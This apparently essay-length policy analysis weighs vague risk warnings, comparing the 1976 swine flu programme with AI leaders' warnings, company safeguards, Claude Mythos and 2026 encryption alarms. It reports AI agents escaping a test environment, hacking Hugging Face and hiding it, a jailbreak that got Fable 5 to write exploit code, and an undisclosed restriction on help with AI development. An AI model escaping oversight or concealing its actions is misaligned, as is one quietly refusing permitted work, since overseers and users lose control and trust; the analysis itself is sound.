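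Another reader of the essay pointed out that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how hard people try to prevent one. A forecaster may give a low estimate because they expect strong safeguards, in which case the estimate is no reason to skip them. Stating the assumption in the question would solve this problem, whereas finding better forecasters would not. According to MIT Sloan, the Delphi study did this by asking about each risk twice, once with current practices and once with reasonable, cost-effective precautions added. The difference between the two answers also gives a rough idea of r, the share of the loss that a precaution prevents.

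### Risks that can be checked sooner

Most of these objections are weaker for narrower questions, such as how much money people will lose to cyber-enabled crime. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in such losses to the FBI in 2025, about double the 2022 figure, so forecasters have past data to work from. LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the figures are $46 billion and $70 billion. The FBI's annual totals will show which forecasts were closer, although they don't separate out AI's share and don't include unreported losses.

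Forecasters can also break an attack into steps and estimate the probability of each. To black out a city, an attacker has to find a weakness in a power company's network, get in, reach the control systems and do damage that engineers can't quickly undo. Testers can measure how much an AI model helps with each step, and experts who disagree about the overall probability can find out which step they disagree about. But errors multiply. If each of the four estimates is twice what it should be, the result is sixteen times what it should be.

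Experts can estimate the risk of biological misuse in the same way. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI models passed certain tests. Researchers can check whether a model passes without waiting for an epidemic.

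## AI leaders' warnings and what governments did, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed it. The statement gave no probability or date and proposed no measures. By the end of November 2026, the heads of AI companies had issued many more warnings, and Congress had not passed a safety law for the most advanced AI.

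### From Bletchley to Paris

Governments adopted some of this language in November 2023, when the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. That is weaker than Sencer's "strong possibility", since almost any powerful technology has the potential for catastrophe.

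Governments took some modest measures at about the same time or soon after. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute to test models, although it had set aside the first £100 million in April, before the extinction statement. Two days before the declaration, President Joe Biden ordered companies training the very largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI, without passing any federal rules instead. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei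 publicly fought this attempt. The Senate rejected the proposal by 99 to 1.

The Bletchley Declaration had given no probability, so nobody had to explain in 2025 why the danger now seemed smaller. The change of tone had little to do with the amount of binding law. In August 2025 the European Union's obligations for the most capable models took effect, and in September California required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Lawmakers began working on the European rules before the extinction statement.

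### The warnings of 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and sensibly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. Like "serious", "real" is vague, because it can describe a risk of 1 percent or 50 percent.

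In August OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a testing environment onto the internet. ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, and tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test, and the damage was small.

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said the people building AI thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days Amodei (2026) published a more specific warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called the risks of AI "serious" and worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions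 of dollars in damage.

That warning gave a severity, a time limit and a condition, which is more than most official risk statements give, but it didn't give a probability. Suppose the damage would be $300 billion and slowing down would prevent a tenth of it. Slowing down would then be worth $300 million on average if "could" meant a 1 percent chance, and $9 billion if it meant 30 percent.

Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

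On September 12, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that both men supported the call. Altman wrote that AI could go "very badly". Musk, the head of xAI, pointed to his own 2014 post, which said AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Neither statement gives a probability or a date, and a warning from 2014 is not evidence that the danger had recently grown.

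### The dispute over "apocalyptic" rhetoric

At an event in New York on September 21, members of a United Nations scientific panel on AI criticized the tone of the debate. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* quotes Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful" when a reporter asked about Coxon. Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the panel, complained that people talked as if AI would either kill everyone or hardly matter.

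This doesn't mean the panel thought the risk was small. When it published its preliminary report in July, its other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is close to the "cannot be ruled out" in Sencer's memo, and just as hard to refute or act on. In New York, Bengio made the more useful request that scientists separate what they know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, and discuss both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

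The warning also changed as reporters repeated it. *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about the same event, left out Coxon's "could" and reported that developers believed AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. Mathews had made the same change in 1976 when he said that a possible pandemic "will" come.

Chen also quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told CBS that the chance of 2030 being the end of the world was "0%" and that scaring people was irresponsible. This was the only number in the exchange and, taken literally, the hardest claim to defend, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Huang probably meant that the chance was too small to worry about, but when the harm is so large, it matters a great deal how small the chance is.

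| Source of the statement | Words about the risk | Probability | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | "Risk of extinction" | None | None | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None | None | None |
| AI company employees, July 2026 | "A real risk" | None | None | None |
| Coxon, September 2026 | "Could kill us all" | None | End of the decade | None |
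| Amodei, September 2026 | "Could" take over the internet | None | 6 to 12 months | More capable agents, equally badly behaved |
| Huang, September 2026 | Not the end of the world | "0%" | 2030 | None |

### A voluntary accord and two blocked bills

For a few weeks it looked as if Congress might act. A draft Senate bill would have let Washington block unsafe AI models, given AI companies a legal duty of care and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Trump opposed regulation and, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), members could not agree on what to do. By September 29 the Senate talks had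 stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a joint bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republicans also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. One came from the Democratic senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep trying, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026). The Senate's fast-track procedure requires unanimous consent, so a single objection can stop a bill. Safety reviews therefore remained voluntary under federal law.

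Earlier in the month Trump had called the AI safety warnings a "hoax". On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what the companies agreed to:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
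- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes problems

The accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Trump also signed an order that day requiring federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

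The accord still had some value because six competing companies agreed in writing that outsiders should audit their controls. Journalists and investors can check whether the companies hire auditors. The accord cost the government almost nothing, but companies that ignore it face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

OpenAI went further than the accord required. Lau and colleagues report that it joined Anthropic in promising to slow development and that it paused training of its most capable models. But on the day of the signing it introduced products designed to let AI act more independently. Florida meanwhile sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, a restriction that would bind the company if the state succeeded.

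### Six weeks, or two to three days

On November 30, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people could make the risks of AI "very small" with "the right choices". He rejected comparing building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what companies and governments do. But he could still have given one probability for careful development and another for the current race, as the experts in the Delphi study did. Readers cannot tell whether "very small" means 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. For a danger to all of humanity, that difference affects how much precaution is justified and how strong the case is for continuing to build AI.

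The essay also announced that, as a precaution, Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the files a thief would need to run it) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it follows its developers' intentions). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

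Anthropic also paused some model launches and promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

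The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results.

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, 4 weeks for AI that automates nearly all office work |
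| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposed for a law | About 2 months for automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for automated office work |

The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues during it. The 14-day wait would matter more because it would apply repeatedly, but only if the company kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress. So far, Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The model behind all these estimates also relies on assumptions about AI progress that nobody has been able to test.

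The delay could be worthwhile even if powerful AI arrives on the same day as before, if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make theft of the weights much harder. Postponing dangerous capabilities was not its main purpose. The announcement refers to "a higher standard" of alignment and security without defining it, so outsiders cannot tell when Anthropic has met it. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if necessary, which leaves open Alexander's question about what evidence would lead it to do so.

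A company acting alone also has too little reason to take costly precautions. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a botnet would do $300 billion in damage and that Anthropic could avert 5 percent of it by spending $1 billion. The spending would be worthwhile for society if the probability of the botnet were above 1/(0.05 × 300), or about 7 percent. If only a tenth of the damage would fall on Anthropic, and the company counted only its own losses, the probability would have to be above about 67 percent.

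### Incidents, China and voters

The order of events suggests that incidents changed companies' behavior more than warnings did. Amodei's January warning was at least as alarming as the one in September, but it led to no comparable promises. Anthropic had already temporarily changed its pace by September 2, before the second essay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not one-off decisions. The accord also specifically covers models that "hack or access" computer systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models had done.

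The essay probably mattered too, since it gave other company heads a proposal to endorse. But it appeared so soon after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation that nobody can separate its effect from theirs. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that concern about future risks can change what a company does, because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it.

Fear of losing to China limited the precautions anyone would take. Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he estimated that the American lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Fudan University's account of one proposal for a pause explains that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer, so a pause would have to be collective and verified. The White House took a small step in this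 direction when it began setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed.

Voters, however, favored more caution. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The poll came after the warnings and the attacks, so it cannot show which worried people more. With an election on November 3, Trump had a reason to do something visible about AI safety. But he also wanted more data centers, and AI executives and investors were among the largest donors to a political committee that supported him. A voluntary accord let him respond to voters without imposing requirements on the companies.

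### Underreaction, protectionism or marketing

Lifland thinks the response fell far short of the danger. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China, so the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Expert estimates give this view some support. The LEAP panel's median estimate is a 0.3 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030 that kills more than 800 million people, which amounts to an expected toll of at least 2.4 million deaths.

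That probability is shaky, but even if it is a hundred times too high, the average is still 24,000 deaths. Compulsory audits that averted only 1 percent of them would save 240 lives, which would justify spending far more than auditing a few companies is likely to cost. The failure to require even audits and incident reports nationally therefore looks like an underreaction across a wide range of estimates. The case for a long pause is much less secure, because a pause would cost far more and might achieve little if other countries kept going.

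Some critics fear instead that alarm will produce rules that protect the largest companies. An audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, but 20 percent at one with $100 million. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could also preserve their lead, and Amodei's September essay recommends coordination partly because it would not require "sacrificing commercial advantage". Rules could also fall hardest on open-source models, which anyone can download and no company can withdraw after release. In July nearly every major technology company, though not Anthropic, signed a letter asking the Trump administration to protect these models, according to The AI Daily Brief.

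This is a reason to write the rules carefully, for example by exempting smaller developers, as Biden's order did by covering only models trained with enormous computing power. But the federal government imposed no such rules in 2026. The dispute was also not simply between large and small companies, since the letter's supporters included some of the world's largest, led by Nvidia and Microsoft.

Others see the warnings as advertising, since a product that might end civilization must be very powerful. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "reads as a positioning statement". *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a blog post by saanyaojha, rejected the charge that he was protecting his market position. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked stock prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. Companies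 list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

Delaying a model and moving 100 engineers is expensive in a close race, so the warnings are probably not just marketing. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The other side has commercial motives too, since a slowdown would leave Huang with unsold chips. The motives of the people giving the warnings do not show how large the danger is. Sauvik Das, a Carnegie Mellon professor quoted by ABC11, raised a more relevant objection when he said he had not seen a convincing account of how an AI could escape human control and destroy society. He did think AI could make it much easier for people to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon.

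### Why 1976 produced a program

The 1976 warning of a "strong possibility" led to a national program, while the 2026 warning that AI "could kill us all" led to a voluntary accord. The 1976 wording was no stronger, so the strength of the wording does not explain the difference. Sencer's memo gave Ford a plan he could approve, with a price of $134 million and a deadline set by the egg supply. The AI company employees asked for help in developing tools that did not yet exist, and Amodei's proposals for limiting the pace of AI required agreement among rival companies and governments.

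Binding limits on AI would also burden different people than the swine flu program did. Taxpayers paid for the vaccine, and its manufacturers gained the government as a customer. Limits on AI would restrict some of the country's richest companies and a technology that Trump regarded as part of his legacy. A vaccine also protects its recipients whatever other countries do, whereas slowing AI in one country helps less if others catch up.

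In 1976, Ford asked for objections in the Cabinet Room and heard none. In 2026, prominent experts disagreed publicly about AI risk, so a politician who did not want to act could quote one of them. The 1918 pandemic had also shown how deadly a flu virus could be, while the worst AI incident so far had done little damage.

Ford and Trump each had an election to think about. Mathews believed that no politician could survive refusing to pay for a vaccine if a pandemic then came. Trump could be blamed for a disaster if he did too little about AI, or for losing to China if he did too much.

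## AI companies' precautions against dangers they cannot rule out

AI companies have also taken precautions under rules they wrote themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against people trying to make biological weapons, because the company "could not rule out the need" for them. In 1976 Sencer wrote that further swine flu outbreaks "cannot be ruled out". Neither statement gives a minimum probability for the danger, so whether each precaution made sense depends on its downsides and how much harm it could prevent.

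### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous AI ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic's threshold for weapons was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's equivalent, which it calls "High" capability, was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Before releasing a model, the companies test it on tasks that resemble parts of what these people would need to do.

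Under the policy Anthropic followed in 2025, a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet established that it was far enough below one. Doubt was therefore enough to require more protection, without proof that the model was dangerous. Because the threshold is based on what a model can do, testers can examine it before anyone is hurt.

### Claude Opus 4

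Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than the company's previous best model on tests related to weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also reported that Opus 4 performed differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards, and explained that this takes longer to determine as models get close to the threshold. So it released the model with those safeguards and continued testing.

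The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were meant to stop long, step-by-step assistance, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past the safeguards, and let vetted organizations apply for exemptions. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, to make the model's weights harder to steal. Because the weights are so large, a slow transfer gives staff time to notice a theft.

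Anthropic expected the classifiers to need a moderate amount of extra computing and block some legitimate requests. It said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Anthropic was unsure about the model's ability. For an epidemic to follow, someone would still have to want to cause one, get past the safeguards, and succeed at laboratory work that often fails. A reader who took "could not rule out" as a statement about mass death would be making the same mistake as someone who heard "chances are even" in 2002 and took it as the odds of a smallpox attack.

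### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code for its user. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach" and treat it as High capability. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone produce a biological weapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. One OpenAI employee said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without these safeguards. OpenAI used almost the same wording for its next major model, GPT-5.

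In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, called the classification a significant step. But *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, pointed out that the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. If so, the scores don't explain why OpenAI treated the agent, but not o3, as High capability. Perhaps o3 should have had the same safeguards, or perhaps OpenAI gave weight to the agent's ability to act on the web. The phrase "no definitive evidence" fits either explanation, because it would be true whether a model had a 1 percent or a 90 percent chance of crossing the threshold.

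### What the experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median specialist's estimates of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Most of the 46 specialists surveyed had doctorates, and 59 percent had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

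| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 percent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live flu virus | 1.25 percent |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4 percent |

The safeguards in the last row are company measures against jailbreaks and a law requiring firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together they remove about 90% of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). An AI company could achieve only part of that reduction itself, because legislators would have to pass the screening law.

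Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the specialists' answers then implied that the annual risk was five times as high as they had thought.

A later survey casts doubt on this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 77 forecasters and specialists, questioned after o3 had passed the test, still gave a median estimate of 0.3 percent for 2028. These were different people from those in the earlier study, and their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have raised the figure. The specialists in the earlier study may have overestimated how much a test score reveals about practical danger. They also estimated a higher risk if AI passed the test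 than if it enabled half of non-experts to make flu virus, though the latter sounds more dangerous.

Parry and colleagues focused on a randomized trial of that practical danger. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete all three core tasks, but 6.6 and 5.2 percent did. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

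The trial suggests that AI models in the summer of 2025 gave novices less practical help than their test scores implied, so Anthropic and OpenAI may have added their safeguards before they were needed. But with two groups of equal size, about four people succeeded in one and five in the other, which is too few to exclude a doubling of the success rate. The trial also doesn't cover later models. Respondents said they would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7 percent if a future trial found a fivefold improvement.

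### Pricing "cannot rule out"

The break-even formula can show how likely a dangerous ability would have to be for safeguards to be worth their cost. Suppose a model with that ability raises the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3 to 1.25 percent, as in the study, and that one company's safeguards avert only a tenth of the increase because attackers could turn to other models. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, the study's minimum, the added risk would amount to 950 expected deaths a year, and the safeguards would prevent 95 of them.

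*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a similar increase in risk, from 0.15 to 1 percent a year, for attacks by lone individuals. It puts the expected harm at 12,000 deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and a value of about $8.3 million per life. The table uses both death tolls, with invented costs for two precautions and the same one-tenth reduction for each.

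| Precaution | Yearly cost | Break-even chance that the model has the ability, at 100,000 deaths | At 1.4 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous requests | $40 million | 5 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Withhold the model | $2 billion | Not worth it even if certain | 18 percent |

A company that can't rule out the ability has a good case for the filter unless it thinks the chance is very small. But it has almost no basis for deciding whether to withhold the model if it knows only that it can't rule out the ability. It would also need a probability and a better estimate of how many people an epidemic would kill.

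### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

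Anthropic made this decision because it had seen that Mythos Preview could find the flaws. It still had to guess how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts the decision with OpenAI's earlier delay in releasing GPT-2, a much weaker model whose effects OpenAI did not know.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company's threshold policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Since February 2026, Anthropic had put less emphasis on whether a test ruled an ability in or out and more on its own judgment of the overall risk. It found it "hard to be confident" whether the model crossed the threshold for helping people make known biological weapons. It applied classifiers anyway and described the remaining risk of catastrophe as "very low but not negligible".

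An overall risk judgment is more useful to decision-makers than a pass or fail, but only if they can tell what it means. "Very low but not negligible" is no more precise than the "low but not zero" of the 2002 smallpox discussions. "Catastrophe" is unclear too. In its policy, Anthropic uses the word for harms as extreme as threats to human existence, while the definition it uses for regulators starts at more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had reached top scores on many of the company's objective tests, which left the company relying more on subjective judgment.

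OpenAI took a milder precaution against cyberattacks by adding safeguards to a model it released in March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity.

### The response from officials and banks

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting about it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) quotes White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett saying that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". That condition hardly answers Alexander's question, since nobody can tell when it has been met.

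The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) reports that the warning caused panic among executives and officials. Their known responses were more measured. Stanciuc's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (2026) reports that on April 29 the regulator emailed banks and insurers that models like Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", meaning that banks would have less time to fix a flaw before somebody exploited it. The European Central Bank told banks in May to fix flaws faster and later set a deadline of October 31 for closing gaps in their defenses, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks* (2026). Fixing software flaws is worthwhile whether or not an AI finds them first, so these measures would have had some value even if the warning had been exaggerated.

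US regulators were less clear about what they wanted. They had still set no formal expectations at the end of May, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). Ovais Rehman Shah, a law student at Cornell, notes in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment, that the April meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. Each bank had to work out for itself what the warning required. Shah wants regulators to define in advance what justifies such a meeting and to send a confidential written summary afterward. A summary would also make the warning less likely to become stronger as people repeated it, as Sencer's did on its way to the budget office.

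### Blocked requests and a recalled model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its newest Mythos model with safeguards for public use. Days later, on June 12, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone who was not a US national, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models in response. The government did not publish the order.

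Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company admitted the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

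On the public evidence, the order looks like an overreaction. It cut off all users from both models for more than two weeks because of a weakness that a narrower fix largely removed. The government may have known of a greater danger, but it kept its reasons secret, so outsiders could not judge.

Some of Anthropic's safeguards also went too far. Anthropic at first restricted some of the help Fable 5 gave with developing advanced language models, and did not tell users. It estimated that this affected 0.03 percent of traffic. After complaints, it made the restrictions visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". In August, after consulting experts, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to block far fewer harmless questions.

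### How far the likeness to 1976 goes

These corrections were possible because a company can change a filter while people are using the model. Ford's program could stop vaccinating people but could not undo the 45 million injections it had already given. The AI measures also came in stages, unlike Sencer's "go or no go" choice, which allowed no intermediate step. Selected partners got Mythos Preview two months before the public got Fable 5.

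Anthropic had only partly answered Alexander's question about Opus 4. It said what finding would let it remove the safeguards but set no date for reaching a conclusion. Eleven months later, it was still unsure whether a much more capable model crossed a similar threshold. AI companies have a better reason to keep their safeguards than the officials of 1976 had to keep theirs. The danger of swine flu shrank with every month without an outbreak, while each new AI model is more likely than the last to have the dangerous ability.

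### Companies as their own judges

The company that sells a model also chooses the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. It can also rewrite its safety policy, as Anthropic did in 2026. Outsiders may not even be able to check whether a safeguard exists. *ChatGPT Agent* calls OpenAI's security standard vague and says a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

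Anthropic says that outside groups, including government organizations, test its models and that it pays researchers to break its safeguards. It withholds details of the attacks it fears most to avoid encouraging them. Outside tests do check what a model can do, but the company still decides how much risk is acceptable. Keeping methods of attack secret also doesn't justify withholding a probability.

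The phrase "cannot rule out" can justify almost any policy. As models improve, companies will be able to rule out fewer dangers, so a company or government could use the phrase to justify withholding every new model. A company that wanted to do nothing could point to the lack of "definitive evidence". Anthropic argued that adding protections to Opus 4 early gave it time to improve them before they became essential. That is a good argument for a filter with few drawbacks, even if the model turns out to be harmless. It is much weaker for steps with larger drawbacks, such as withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. If Anthropic had published an estimate of the chance that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, say 20 percent, outsiders could have judged which of these steps the danger justified.

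## The encryption warnings of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US government issued two statements about weaknesses that AI companies had found in encryption now in use. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, warned of "a significant threat". In the other, the NSA and two other agencies wrote that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true, but neither included a probability or a date. By early Saturday, December 5, bitcoin had lost about 30 percent of its value.

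### What post-quantum cryptography is

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233. Finding the two factors of 3,233 takes some trial and error, and nobody has published a practical way to factor a well-chosen number of 600 digits. RSA, a method from the 1970s, depends on this problem. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem and needs much shorter keys. Computers use both methods to agree on secret keys and to make digital signatures, which prove that a message or payment came from the right person.

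A quantum computer uses quantum physics to do certain calculations very quickly. A large enough one could reverse both kinds of sum, but nobody has built one that large. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes post-quantum cryptography as a family of algorithms designed to withstand such machines. These algorithms run on ordinary computers.

In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards, published the first post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM for keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, regular grids of points. Finding the grid point nearest a given spot is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. Both use "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns keep the keys small but might also help an attacker.

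### From Monday to Saturday

The alarm started before the government published anything. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports rumors the week before that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every puzzle whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. A practical method for solving all such puzzles quickly would defeat most encryption.

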